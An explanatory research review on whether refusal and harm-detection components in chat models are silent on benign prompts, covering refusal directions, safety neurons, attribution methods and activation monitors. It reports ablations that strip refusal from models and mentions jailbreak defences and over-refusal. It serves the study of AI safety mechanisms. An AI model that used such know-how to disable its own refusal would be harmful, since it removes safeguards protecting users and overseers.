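# Do refusal and harm-detection components in language models stay dormant on benign prompts?

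## What would it mean for a refusal mechanism to be dormant?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time. Chat models, such as ChatGPT or the chat versions of Llama and Qwen, are language models that developers have trained further to follow instructions, hold a conversation and refuse harmful requests. Researchers have found parts inside these networks that help to produce the refusals. Most requests to chat models are harmless, which raises the question of what those parts do when there is nothing to refuse.

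A common view is that refusal components do nothing while a user asks for a soup recipe or help with a spreadsheet, and switch on when a request is harmful. In *Tripwire*, a defence against prompts designed to get round refusal, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) conjecture a version of this, in which certain neurons activate selectively on harmful input and their sustained activation triggers the computation that produces a refusal. "Selectively" could mean that a neuron is somewhat more active on harmful prompts than on others, or that it is at zero on everything else. The claim that safety components are dormant requires the second, stronger meaning.

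### Inside a chat model

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Every token position then keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, but every layer reads from it and adds a result back into it. Each layer does this twice, once with an attention block and once with a feed-forward block, usually called an MLP. If $x_i$ is the stream at position $i$, then

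$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \text{Attn}(x_{1:i}), \qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = \tilde{x}_i + \text{MLP}(\tilde{x}_i).$$

The attention block consists of heads that work in parallel. Each head moves information between tokens by reading from the streams of earlier positions and writing a weighted mixture into the stream of the current one. The MLP block consists of neurons and works on one position at a time. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the common view of neurons as pattern detectors. Each neuron's input weights respond to some pattern in the stream, and the block adds the neuron's output vector to the stream in proportion to its activation. The word "component" covers any part whose activity one can read separately, whether a whole block, a head or a neuron.

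Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so the model's final scores for the next token are a sum to which each component contributes directly. This is why we can say that a component pushes towards refusal by some amount. Components can also cancel each other, so a total push of zero on a harmless prompt might come from twenty components at zero, or from one at +4 and another at −4.

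Chat models receive the user's words inside a chat template, a fixed frame of special tokens that marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Researchers often take measurements at the template tokens that follow the request, because by then the model has processed the whole request and is about to answer. Zhao and colleagues measure each neuron only at the last token, so a zero there does not rule out activity at earlier positions.

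Refusal comes largely from training done after the model has learned to predict text. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) describes how developers fine-tune models in several rounds to make them helpful and harmless. Some developers train on example dialogues in which the model refuses harmful requests. Others compare replies and train the model to make the preferred one more likely. Both methods score only what the model writes, so they penalise a component that spoils ordinary answers but don't reward it for staying at zero on benign prompts. A component that weakly promotes refusal without changing the reply satisfies the training as well as an inactive one does.

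*SafeEvo* (2026) reports that models without any alignment training already refused between 15% and 48% of harmful queries. It also extracts what it calls refusal circuits from those models. A circuit here is a small set of heads and neurons, and the connections between them, that accounts for a particular behaviour. The circuits in *SafeEvo* hold under 1% of a model's parameters. Each one, run alone, refused every harmful query in a set unlike the one used to find it, though a circuit that refused every query, harmful or not, would get the same score. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) proposes a more structured circuit, in which detection heads, refusal heads and safety neurons have separate functions.

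*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) studies coarser units, namely whole attention and MLP blocks. In four models, intervening on between 28% and 48% of the blocks that feed the refusal signal was enough to reproduce most of the effect of intervening on all of them. These figures do not conflict with the percentage in *SafeEvo*, which counts parameters rather than blocks.

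Researchers usually decide which components belong to such a circuit by ablation, which means removing a component's contribution and seeing what changes. Models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the right components are removed. Because this result concerns only harmful requests, a component can be included in the circuit regardless of what it does on benign ones.

### Silent, below threshold, inert

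"Dormant" could mean at least three things about a component, and each predicts a different measurement.

A component is *silent* if its activation is at or near zero on benign prompts. The network still computes a silent component. It applies a neuron's input weights to the residual stream at every token of every prompt, harmless or not, but the result can be zero. If a component is silent, recordings over a large and varied set of ordinary prompts should show almost no activation.

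A component is *below threshold* if it is active on benign prompts, but too weakly to cause a refusal. Its recorded activity would then vary across ordinary prompts, coming closer on some than on others to the level where the model starts to refuse. The model should mistakenly refuse some harmless requests near that level, and modestly strengthening the signal should make it refuse others. When Arditi and colleagues added the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts to the residual stream, models refused plainly harmless instructions, including a request for three health benefits of yoga. So the later stages of refusal work on benign prompts when the signal is strong enough. The experiment does not show whether the signal was zero or merely low beforehand.

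A component is *inert* if removing it does not change the model's behaviour on benign prompts. Testing this requires ablating the component, because recording its activity does not show how it affects behaviour.

Research outside AI safety offers a clear example of a component that is inactive on some text and can be removed there with little effect. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) calls an attention head dormant on a given token if it contributes minimally to the residual stream, and active if its contribution is significant. One head in Llama 2 7B is dormant on Wikipedia text because it attends to the first token, whose value vector is very small. On code from GitHub, it attends to other tokens and becomes active. Zeroing the head made the model's predictions much worse on code but hardly changed them on Wikipedia. Trained transformers can therefore contain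 components that are active on one kind of input and dormant on another, but whether refusal components behave this way is an empirical question.

Most cases are less tidy. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared twelve ways of scoring a head as inactive, some based on where it attends, some on the vectors it reads and some on the size of its output. In Llama 3.1 8B the scores picked out different heads. The best agreement between any two was an overlap of 0.58, where 1 would mean identical sets. The researchers then zeroed the supposedly inactive heads in 14 models during MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and asked how many heads could go while accuracy stayed within 1%. With the attention pattern as the guide, the average was under 5%. With the best of the other scores it was more than 12%.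 In one chat model, OLMo 2 7B Instruct, the gap was 1.5% against 19.5%. Some heads that look dormant from their attention pattern have sizeable outputs all the same. (An exam scored on a single answer letter is also a lenient test of inertness, since a head might matter for a long reply and not for a letter.)

A component that is perfectly silent on a prompt, meaning it outputs exactly zero at every position, is also inert on that prompt, because replacing its output with zero changes nothing. But a component can also be active on every benign prompt and still be inert, because other components do the same work or because nothing downstream depends on its output there.

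A component whose activity is too weak to cause a refusal may or may not be inert, because the same activity could still affect something else, such as the factual content of the answer. When Siu and colleagues removed the refusal signal from every block that contributes to it, Phi-4-Mini's MMLU score fell by 22 points, while Qwen3-4B's fell by less than one. At least in Phi-4-Mini, the signal overlapped with processing the model uses for ordinary tasks.

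Measurements of dormancy are also approximate, and they usually rely on an average. Siu and colleagues warn that a mean near zero is ambiguous, because the component may contribute little or may take positive and negative values that cancel.

### Two components with the same difference

These senses are easy to confuse. Suppose, for example, that only two components affect refusal, and that the model refuses when the sum of their contributions exceeds 5.5.

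| | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component A | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Component B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The model refuses harmful prompts, where the total activity of A and B is 6, and answers harmless ones, where it is 4. Someone who compares average activity on the two kinds of prompt finds a difference of 1 for both A and B, and might report two equally good harm detectors. But only B is inactive on harmless prompts, since A's activity falls only from 5 to 4.

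Ablation on harmful prompts does not distinguish A from B, because removing either one stops the refusal. The total falls to 1 without A and to 5 without B. On harmless prompts the total is 0 without A and 4 without B, and the model answers as before in both cases. Both components are therefore inert in the decision to refuse on harmless prompts, although A is active throughout. If another part of the network used A's output of 4 to set the tone of the reply, A would no longer be inert, but the numbers in the table would stay the same.

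A's steady 4 is a tonic signal, a push towards refusal that is present whatever the prompt says. The term comes from Siu and colleagues, who found something like A and B in real models. For each block in the refusal mechanisms, they measured the cosine similarity between the block's output at the last token and the refusal direction, separately on harmful and harmless prompts. The MLP blocks' outputs generally pointed towards refusal on both. Several attention blocks' outputs pointed towards refusal on harmful prompts, but their alignment fell to zero or became negative on harmless ones, most clearly at layer 13 of Phi-4-Mini and layers 11 and 18 of Qwen3-4B. Siu and colleagues interpret this as the MLP blocks supplying a constant push that the attention blocks adjust according to content. Cosine similarity ignores the length of an output, so these results don't show how strongly the MLP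 blocks push towards refusal on harmless prompts.

### What a search for differences can find

Most studies of refusal look for components whose activity differs between harmful and harmless prompts. This is a sensible way to find components that carry information about harm, but it is nearly useless for determining whether a component is silent on harmless prompts, because taking the difference discards its baseline activity on those prompts.

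The selection procedure in *Tripwire* is careful, and it shows the problem well. Zhao and colleagues record every neuron on 200 harmful prompts, 200 benign instructions and 200 exam questions. Write $\mu_h$, $\mu_s$ and $\mu_u$ for a neuron's three averages. The neuron stays in the running if $\mu_h > \mu_s$, if the gap is statistically significant after a correction for testing so many neurons at once, and if

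$$\rho = \frac{\mu_u - \mu_s}{\mu_h - \mu_s} \le 0.5,$$

which drops neurons that respond to exam questions much as they respond to harm. They rank the survivors by the probability that a randomly drawn harmful activation exceeds a randomly drawn benign one. Now add 4 to every activation of some neuron, on all 600 prompts. All three averages rise by 4, so every gap and the ratio $\rho$ stay put, and neither the spread nor the ranking moves. The neuron passes or fails exactly as it did before. With equal spreads, A and B would come out of the procedure with identical scores.

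The popular alternatives also miss baseline activity on harmless prompts. A logistic-regression probe, which predicts harm from a weighted sum of activations, includes a constant term that absorbs any baseline. The refusal direction is defined as the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones, so the baseline cancels out.

Zhao and colleagues also note that harmful and benign activations differ statistically on almost every neuron, so they keep a fixed number of top-ranked neurons instead of applying a cutoff. In Qwen2.5 7B, they keep at most 2,500 out of about a million. They measure each neuron before the nonlinearity, the step that reduces most negative values to nearly zero. A neuron whose gate value is −6 on harmless prompts and −5 on harmful ones shows a difference of 1 but passes on almost nothing in either case, so whether it counts as silent depends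 partly on whether one measures it before or after that step.

Some of the difference may have little to do with harm, because lists of harmful requests and lists of ordinary instructions also differ in topic, vocabulary and form. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024) reduces these other differences by using harmful and harmless queries that share a verb, such as "how to construct a false narrative" and "how to construct a sturdy bridge". It also distinguishes two reasons a model might comply with a harmful query. The model may fail to recognise the harm, or it may recognise the harm and still not refuse. A component that is dormant in the sense of not producing a refusal could therefore still be active in recognising harm.

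### What depends on the answer

Zhao and colleagues describe a persistent trade-off in existing defences between stronger refusal and performance on benign tasks, which they attribute partly to neurons that serve both safety and general functions. If refusal components were inactive on benign prompts and no other function used them, developers could amplify them with little effect on ordinary users. *Tripwire* does not rely on this assumption. One version of its method uses a detector to decide when to intervene, so requests it judges benign pass through the unmodified model. The stated reason is that some of the selected neurons may still carry useful knowledge.

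Over-refusal, the refusal of a benign request, also looks different under each sense of dormancy. In the invented example, a harmless prompt sits at 4 and the model refuses above 5.5, which leaves a margin of 1.5. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program might raise B from 0 to 2 because it contains a violent verb, and the model would refuse. If A sent no tonic signal and the threshold were adjusted to match, the same error in B might still cause a refusal, and a developer would have to fix B. With A active, the developer could also lower the baseline. Telling these situations apart requires measuring the absolute level of activity on benign prompts, because a difference in activity between prompts does not reveal it.

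If harm leaves a trace inside the model, an operator could also monitor for that trace instead of running a separate filter. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trained small classifiers on the final-layer activations of Llama 3.1 8B and reached F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into one number, of 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks of harmful content. Such a classifier can work even if no component is silent on benign prompts, as long as the activations for harmful and benign prompts are separable. A simpler monitor that raises an alarm whenever a component fires would need near-perfect silence on benign prompts, because they far outnumber harmful ones. If one request in a thousand is harmful and the component fires on just 1% of the rest, there are about ten false alarms for every real one.

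A monitor also depends on the other half of the claim, that the components activate when there is harm, and there is reason to doubt that they always do. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) examines requests to perform harmless tasks on harmful material supplied by the user. Models often complied. When the prompt told them to do a safety check first, the rate of harmful responses fell below 5% for several of them, including Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo. The study concludes that models can tell harmful content from harmless but that this ability "is not always activated". The evidence is behavioural, so it doesn't show whether harm detection stayed inactive when models complied or activated without affecting the answer. A monitor that reads internal activity would miss the harm in the first case but could still catch it in the second.

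## Does the refusal signal vanish on harmless prompts?

Much of the work on this question starts from the refusal direction, a vector that Arditi and colleagues extracted from each of thirteen open chat models. For the residual stream at layer $l$ and token position $i$, with harmful prompts $D^+$ and harmless prompts $D^-$, the difference in means is

$$r_{i,l} = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{t \in D^+} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{t \in D^-} x_i^{(l)}(t).$$

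The positions are the template tokens after the request, so each model has one candidate vector for every combination of layer and template token. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on held-out prompts, rejected those whose removal noticeably changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts, and kept the one that best controlled refusal. Removing the chosen direction therefore has little effect on harmless prompts partly because they selected it for that property.

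Later studies compute the refusal signal differently. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) sorts prompts by whether the model refused them, instead of by whether a benchmark lists them as harmful. It measures the signal at the last token of the prompt in Qwen3-8B and at the fifth token from the end in Llama-3.1-8B. Because models answer some harmful requests, a direction built from refusals may differ from one built from harmful requests. Numbers for "the refusal signal" from different papers are therefore only loosely comparable.

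### Where harmless prompts fall along the direction

Researchers measure how strongly a prompt expresses the direction $r$ by projecting the prompt's residual-stream vector $x$ onto $r$. The projection is the number $s = x \cdot \hat r$, where $\hat r = r/\lVert r \rVert$ is $r$ scaled to length one.

Harmful prompts score higher on average by construction, at least among the prompts that define the direction. Write $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ for the average vectors on harmful and harmless prompts. The gap between the average projections is then

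$$(\mu^+ - \mu^-)\cdot \hat r = \frac{r \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert} = \lVert r \rVert,$$

which cannot be negative. A higher harmful average is therefore not much of a discovery. It is more informative to ask how far individual prompts overlap and where the harmless ones sit on the scale.

There is fairly clear evidence that the refusal signal separates harmful prompts a model refuses from benign prompts it answers. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) compares projection scores for these two groups. The scores separate cleanly at layer 11, and the gap between their averages peaks at layers 11 and 17. However, the model refused only 68% of the harmful prompts, and the comparison leaves out the ones it answered, so it contrasts the clearest cases. The separation also doesn't show that the signal is dormant on harmless prompts, because they could still activate it less strongly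 than harmful ones do.

An appendix to *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports the refusal signal for harmless prompts at each layer of Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers. Harmful instructions without a chain of thought produce strong positive values, mainly from layer 25 onwards. Harmless instructions produce positive values in the middle layers and negative values in the final ones. The paper interprets the positive values as a safety check in progress and the negative values as the result of that check, which lets the model comply.

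This is plausible, but the heatmaps alone can't establish it. The difference between harmful and harmless instructions is largest at layers 25 to 35, after the layers where the projection on harmless ones is positive. A model that was still assessing every request would produce this pattern, but a model whose middle layers carry a constant offset along the direction, unrelated to assessment, would produce it too. In either case, the projection on harmless instructions goes from positive to negative across the layers rather than staying at zero, and there is no evidence that crossing zero works as an "off" state.

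The residual stream's length tends to grow from block to block, so a raw projection can grow too, even if the direction makes up the same share of the vector. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* avoids this by using cosine similarity, which divides out the length.

### What adding the direction shows

When researchers add the direction to harmless prompts, as in the yoga example, they test a different part of the mechanism, the layers that come after it. In a similar example from *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) asked Llama 3 8B Instruct for five things to keep in mind when considering a career change. The model gave ordinary advice without intervention, but when they added one full copy of the refusal direction, it replied that it couldn't provide guidance on illegal or harmful activities.

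The researchers changed only the residual stream at one layer. The prompt was still a question about careers, yet the later layers produced a refusal, so they don't need further evidence of harm in the text. Models must normally avoid refusing such questions largely because of earlier processing, which determines how much of the direction reaches those layers.

*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* supports this with a more specific intervention. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's activations with a few active units out of many, where each unit usually corresponds to a recognisable concept. Gemma-2-2b-it answers all three of the paper's test prompts, which are close to the border between refusal and compliance. One is about a wet-lab experiment, and the model refused it when the researchers strengthened an earlier unit for infectious disease. The refusal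 matched that topic. So some inputs to refusal are topic-specific and already present before the refusal direction forms.

This inference has two limits. First, adding the whole difference in means moves a harmless prompt about as far along the direction as a typical harmful one, so the result doesn't show how the later layers treat a weak signal. They might suppress small amounts of the direction on harmless prompts but fail to suppress the full amount. Second, the Gemma prompts were chosen to be borderline. A request for a soup recipe might need a much larger intervention, or one on different units, to cause a refusal.

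### The problem of the zero point

It is tempting to define the "off" state as a projection of zero. Marshall and colleagues argue that this assumption has no justification. The zero vector is just the origin of the coordinate system, and a model's typical activations are often far from it. Nor is the typical level of most behaviours in a network "none". They propose measuring the signal from a reference point $v_0$ instead:

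$$\alpha(x) = \frac{r \cdot (x - v_0)}{\lVert r \rVert^2} = \frac{r \cdot x}{\lVert r \rVert^2} - \frac{r \cdot v_0}{\lVert r \rVert^2}.$$

The second term is a constant. A linear function plus a constant is called affine, hence the paper's title. The paper uses $\mu^-$, the average on harmless prompts, as the reference point. The average harmless prompt then scores 0 and the average harmful prompt scores 1.

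Suppose, with invented numbers, that harmless prompts have an average projection of 30 and harmful prompts an average of 40, so that $r$ has length 10. If we measure from the origin, the values of $\alpha$ are 3 and 4, and the signal on harmless prompts looks three quarters as strong as on harmful ones. The values become 0 and 1 if we measure from the harmless average instead, and the signal on harmless prompts looks absent. Whether the refusal signal "vanishes" on harmless prompts therefore depends on which zero point we choose, and the same activations are consistent with either choice.

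Marshall and colleagues have evidence that the choice between zero and the harmless average matters in practice. They tested ten models, including Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network that keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at earlier tokens. It produced strings of meaningless characters when they set its projection to zero, but coherent text when they set it to the harmless average. In this model, then, a projection of zero is far from where ordinary activations lie. Setting the projection to zero had a much milder effect in Llama 2. The distance between zero and the normal range evidently varies between models, so a raw projection from one model can't be carried over to another.

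Measuring the refusal signal relative to its average on harmless prompts is a sensible convention, and others use it too. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) subtracts the benign mean from each harmful activation before studying how the activations vary. But this convention can't show whether the signal is dormant on harmless prompts, because it sets their average to zero by definition, whatever the network is doing. It can still show how far individual harmless prompts rise above that average, and whether those that rise furthest are the ones the model comes closest to refusing.

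The refusal signal also isn't completely off at the harmless average. Marshall and colleagues fixed the value of $\alpha$ for every prompt and compared refusal rates. If the position along this one direction were the whole refusal signal, the model would refuse harmful and harmless prompts equally often when they were held at the same value. At 0 and 1, the two averages, some difference remained. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the refusal rates nearly matched only at values beyond the averages, about −0.5 and 1.5. The researchers suggest that the extracted vector may be flawed, or that information about refusal remains elsewhere in the activations. The second explanation fits with *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), which finds sets of refusal-controlling directions with up to five dimensions, and with *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), which extracts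 separate directions for different kinds of refusal. A harmless prompt could score zero on one direction and still carry some signal on another.

### Which blocks write the signal

Because block outputs add up in the residual stream, the refusal direction at a given layer is a sum of contributions from the blocks before it. Siu and colleagues use this to trace the direction to its sources in four models. For each model, they pick the layer where the direction controls refusal best, then look for a small set of earlier blocks that accounts for most of the effect.

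| Model | Layer where the direction is read | Attention blocks in the mechanism | MLP blocks in the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 4, 6, 9, 10, 11 | 4, 6–12 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19 | 12, 14, 16, 18 | 6, 12, 14–18 |
| Phi-4-Mini | 14 | 9, 13 | 4, 6–13 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 17 | 8, 11 | 9–16 |

To compute a block's contribution, Siu and colleagues take its average output on harmful prompts minus its average output on harmless ones. Call that vector $r_c$ for block $c$, and call the full refusal direction $r^*$. The block's attribution is

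$$\alpha_c = \frac{r_c \cdot r^*}{\lVert r^* \rVert^2}.$$

The attributions of all the earlier blocks add up to 1. The blocks in the table account for 0.50 to 0.63 of that total. The rest comes from many blocks whose individual contributions were too small to be selected.

Attention blocks make the largest individual contributions in all four models, even though every mechanism contains fewer attention blocks than MLP blocks. Phi-4-Mini's mechanism, for example, has two attention blocks and nine MLP blocks. In Qwen3-4B and Mistral-Small-3.2, a single attention block seven to ten layers before the point of measurement contributes more than many of the blocks closer to that point. Its output seems to pass through the intervening layers nearly unchanged.

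The structure of a transformer explains much of this. Siu and colleagues read the direction at the last token of the chat template. That token is the same for every prompt, so the residual stream at its position is identical for harmful and harmless prompts when it enters the first layer. Only attention can bring information from the user's words to that position, so the first difference there must come from an attention block. MLP blocks can then amplify the difference, transform it or leave it unchanged.

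The attributions of the MLP blocks are smaller and more evenly spread over the layers. Two of them, at layers 12 and 14 of Qwen3-4B, are negative. A negative attribution means that a block contributes less towards refusal on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. For example, a block that pushes towards refusal by 2 on harmful prompts and by 3 on harmless ones has a negative attribution, although it never pushes against refusal. The formula therefore doesn't support Siu and colleagues' description of these blocks as actively writing against the refusal direction.

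To see the problem, we can split the attribution into its two halves:

$$\alpha_c = b_c^+ - b_c^-, \qquad b_c^{\pm} = \frac{\mu_c^{\pm} \cdot r^*}{\lVert r^* \rVert^2},$$

where $\mu_c^+$ and $\mu_c^-$ are the block's average outputs on harmful and harmless prompts. Dormancy is a question about $b_c^-$, which the subtraction discards, just as it hid the difference between components A and B.

Siu and colleagues plot the cosine similarities behind the term "tonic signal" separately for harmful and harmless prompts. On harmless prompts, MLP outputs still generally point towards refusal, while attention outputs tend to be orthogonal to the refusal direction or to point against it.

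A block whose output is orthogonal (at right angles) to the refusal direction adds nothing along that direction, but it may still add a lot of information about the topic or format of the request. A block whose output points against refusal on harmless prompts isn't dormant even along that direction, because it lowers the total and makes an ordinary answer more likely.

### Is the steady MLP output a push towards refusal?

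A tonic (constantly present) signal in the MLP blocks would be evidence against the idea that refusal components stay dormant on harmless prompts. The evidence for such a signal is suggestive but has several gaps, most obviously about the signal's size. The amount a block adds along the refusal direction is the length of its output multiplied by the output's cosine similarity with that direction. For example, an MLP output of length 2 with a similarity of 0.3 adds 0.6, while an attention output of length 12 with a similarity of 0.1 adds 1.2. A plot of cosine similarities would make the MLP block look three times as important as the attention block, even though it contributes half as much.

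A similar cosine on harmful and harmless prompts doesn't guarantee a similar push, because cosine ignores the length of a block's output. If the output were twice as long on harmful prompts, the push would double but the cosine wouldn't change. The attributions help a little because they account for length. They are modest for most MLP blocks, which suggests that the push doesn't change very much between the two kinds of prompt. Together, the cosines and attributions give the usual sign of the MLP contribution on harmless prompts and the size of its change between harmless and harmful prompts. Neither gives the size of the contribution on harmless prompts, which the tonic reading depends on.

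The choice of zero point is also a problem when measuring blocks. As Marshall and colleagues argue, a positive value measured from the origin doesn't establish that the behaviour is present to some degree. A block's constant output along $r^*$ pushes the model towards refusal only if later layers respond to it that way. During training, they may instead have learned to treat the usual level as a baseline and respond only to departures from it. The cosine similarities would be the same in both cases, so they can't show whether the constant output promotes refusal.

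Weakening the steady MLP output could help show whether it pushes towards refusal or is just an offset that later layers depend on. If it pushes towards refusal, weakening it should make the model less likely to refuse borderline harmless requests, the ones closest to the threshold. If it is an offset, weakening it might disturb the model's answers in other ways, as it did in the RWKV model. Siu and colleagues used harmful prompts in their refusal tests and measured general capabilities on ordinary material, so their results don't show what happens on borderline requests.

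The choice of token also matters, because in all four models the comparison uses only the last template token, which is the same for every prompt. Any part of an MLP block's output that depends only on that token will look constant across prompts, and therefore tonic. The block may be responding to the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the "signal present regardless of input" would then be specific to one position in the template. A comparison across the user's own words could show whether MLP blocks also write towards refusal while the model processes a request for a recipe.

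The range of prompts is narrow too. The harmless set comes from Alpaca, a collection of simple instructions, and the harmful set from benchmarks of plainly dangerous requests. Nearly all the prompts in both sets are short requests for help. A component that responds to the form of a request would be active on both sets and look constant, even if it fell to zero on a page of code or in casual conversation. The plot also shows only the middle half of the prompts for each block, which leaves out the unusual harmless prompts that matter most for over-refusal.

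Siu and colleagues made the comparison on the same training prompts they used to extract the direction. This reuse will somewhat exaggerate the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. But it has no obvious tendency to make MLP outputs point towards refusal on harmless prompts, so it probably doesn't explain the tonic pattern.

Findings about individual layers are less reliable than the contrast between attention and MLP blocks, which holds more generally across the four models. When Siu and colleagues repeated the selection with different random choices between nearly equal blocks, eight blocks appeared in every version of the Phi-4-Mini mechanism and nine others appeared in only some. The attention block at layer 11 of Qwen3-4B is one of their clearest examples of an attention block that discriminates, but it isn't in the mechanism they report for that model. It did replace the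 layer 12 attention block in a rerun.

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026), a broader study of 36 model checkpoints, suggests a different role for MLP blocks deeper in the network. It trains probes to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using a block's output. Averaged over layers, probes on attention outputs do better than probes on MLP outputs in every checkpoint, and the advantage is greatest in the early layers. This agrees with Siu and colleagues. The study also measures how much more each block adds to refusal on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. By this measure, MLP blocks contribute more than attention blocks in all 18 checkpoints trained to follow instructions, with the largest contributions near the end of the network.

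The selectivity of the late MLP blocks only partly conflicts with the finding that MLP blocks push steadily whatever the prompt, because the two studies cover different layers. Siu and colleagues read the refusal direction at around the midpoint of each network or somewhat earlier, and compared only the blocks before that point. Early and middle MLP blocks could therefore write a fairly constant amount, while late ones respond to the difference that attention has brought in. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* provides some causal evidence for this route from attention to the late MLP blocks. Altering early attention outputs shifted the model's final tendency to refuse, and restoring the later MLP outputs undid substantially more of that shift than restoring the later attention outputs.

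The selectivity of the late blocks doesn't show that they are inactive on harmless prompts either, because the study reports the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, not the level on harmless ones.

Whole blocks may also be too coarse a unit for finding silent components. An MLP block sums the outputs of thousands of neurons. Some might fire on every prompt and produce the steady part of the block's output, while others stay at zero unless a request is harmful. The block would then look tonic even though it contained strictly dormant neurons.

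## Do some neurons fire only on harmful prompts?

A neuron that fires only on harmful prompts would be the clearest case of a dormant refusal component. Firing is a matter of degree in current models, though. In the Llama and Qwen families, each neuron $n$ has two sets of input weights, $g_n$ and $u_n$, and its activation is

$$a_n = \sigma(g_n \cdot h)\,(u_n \cdot h),$$

where $h$ is the block's input and $\sigma$ is the nonlinearity, which reduces most negative values to nearly zero. The neuron is silent when either factor is close to zero. Otherwise its activation can be positive or negative. A neuron that goes from 0 on benign prompts to 3 on harmful ones is dormant on benign prompts. A neuron that goes from −3 to 0 is active on benign prompts and silent on harmful ones, yet its activation changes by the same amount.

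Researchers usually look for "safety neurons" by ranking neurons by how much their activation differs between two conditions, such as before and after safety training, on harmful and benign prompts, or on a harmful prompt and an altered copy of it. Because these rankings measure only differences, a neuron can rank high and still fire on benign prompts.

### Neurons that safety training changes

An early study compared two versions of the same model. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on ordinary conversations, then trained them further to prefer harmless replies. They ran the versions from before and after this safety training on the same replies and gave each neuron $i$ a change score:

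$$S_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(a_{i,t}^{\text{before}} - a_{i,t}^{\text{after}}\right)^2}.$$

The sum covers about 40,000 reply tokens from 200 prompts. Those prompts came from conversations in which people tried to get harmful responses, so the ranking doesn't show how neurons behave on benign prompts. Squaring also removes the sign, so a neuron can score equally well whether safety training raised or lowered its activation.

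The researchers kept the 20,000 neurons with the highest scores, between 3% and 6% of each model's total. Copying these neurons' activations from the safety-trained version into the earlier one recovered over 90% of the safety-trained version's performance on a safety measure. The neurons clearly matter for safe replies, but they don't seem to be used only for that. The researchers found that the top neurons in Llama 2 promote words unrelated to safety. One neuron promoted words about food, another conjunctions, and another closing brackets.

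The training method learned a fixed multiplier for each neuron and left the original weights unchanged. This changes a neuron's activation from $a$ to $ma$, where $m$ is the same for a recipe as for a dangerous request. Such a multiplier can't make a neuron selective for harm, because it only strengthens or weakens the neuron's existing responses, although changes in earlier layers can also alter the neuron's input. Developers usually retrain many more weights, so commercial chat models might differ.

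Chen and colleagues also repeated the search with other training goals, including helpfulness and reasoning. The neuron rankings for safety and helpfulness were strongly correlated, but the reasoning rankings were much less similar to either. About 15,000 neurons were important for both safety and helpfulness, whereas two random groups of 20,000 neurons in Llama 2 would share about 1,100.

The two goals required different activations in the shared neurons. When the researchers replaced only these neurons' activations in a safety-trained model with those from a helpfulness-trained one, the safety-trained model became more helpful and less safe. The reverse swap made the helpfulness-trained model safer and less helpful. Both results held in all three models. Chen and colleagues use them to explain the "alignment tax", the loss of helpfulness that often comes with safety training.

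This overlap is evidence against neurons that fire only on harmful prompts. A neuron that stays at zero both before and after training has a change score of zero, so one that ranks highly for helpfulness must be active, before or after training, on the text used for that ranking. If that text was helpfulness prompts, as seems likely from the method, most of the top safety neurons are active on fairly ordinary conversations.

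The evidence is indirect, however. The researchers tested the swaps on a benchmark made largely of risky questions, so they measured helpfulness on those rather than on everyday requests, such as for recipes. The group of 20,000 neurons is also broad, since only 876 neurons in Llama 2 had a change score above 0.1. A few hundred of the 20,000 could be inactive on benign prompts without much affecting the overlap.

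### Neurons that separate harmful from benign prompts

More recent work compares prompts directly. Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, introduce contrastive neuron attribution. They record every MLP neuron at the last token of 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, then calculate

$$\delta_n = \bar a_n^{\text{harmful}} - \bar a_n^{\text{benign}}.$$

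They keep the 0.1% of neurons with the largest $|\delta_n|$. Because this is an absolute value, the group can include neurons that are more active on benign prompts than on harmful ones.

A smaller set of eight harmful and eight benign prompts reduces differences in topic and wording. For example, it contrasts a question about hacking into someone's email account with one about setting up a new account.

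The method also filters out constantly active neurons by excluding any that rank among the 0.1% most active on at least 80% of a varied set of prompts. This removes the most extreme cases, but a neuron that ranks among the top 1% on every prompt could still pass, so the filter doesn't select for neurons that are inactive on benign prompts.

Herring and colleagues tested eight instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Without the selected neurons, the models refused far fewer harmful requests, but their average accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions, stayed within one point of normal. The neurons therefore have little effect on how well the models answer exam questions, though they may still fire on those questions.

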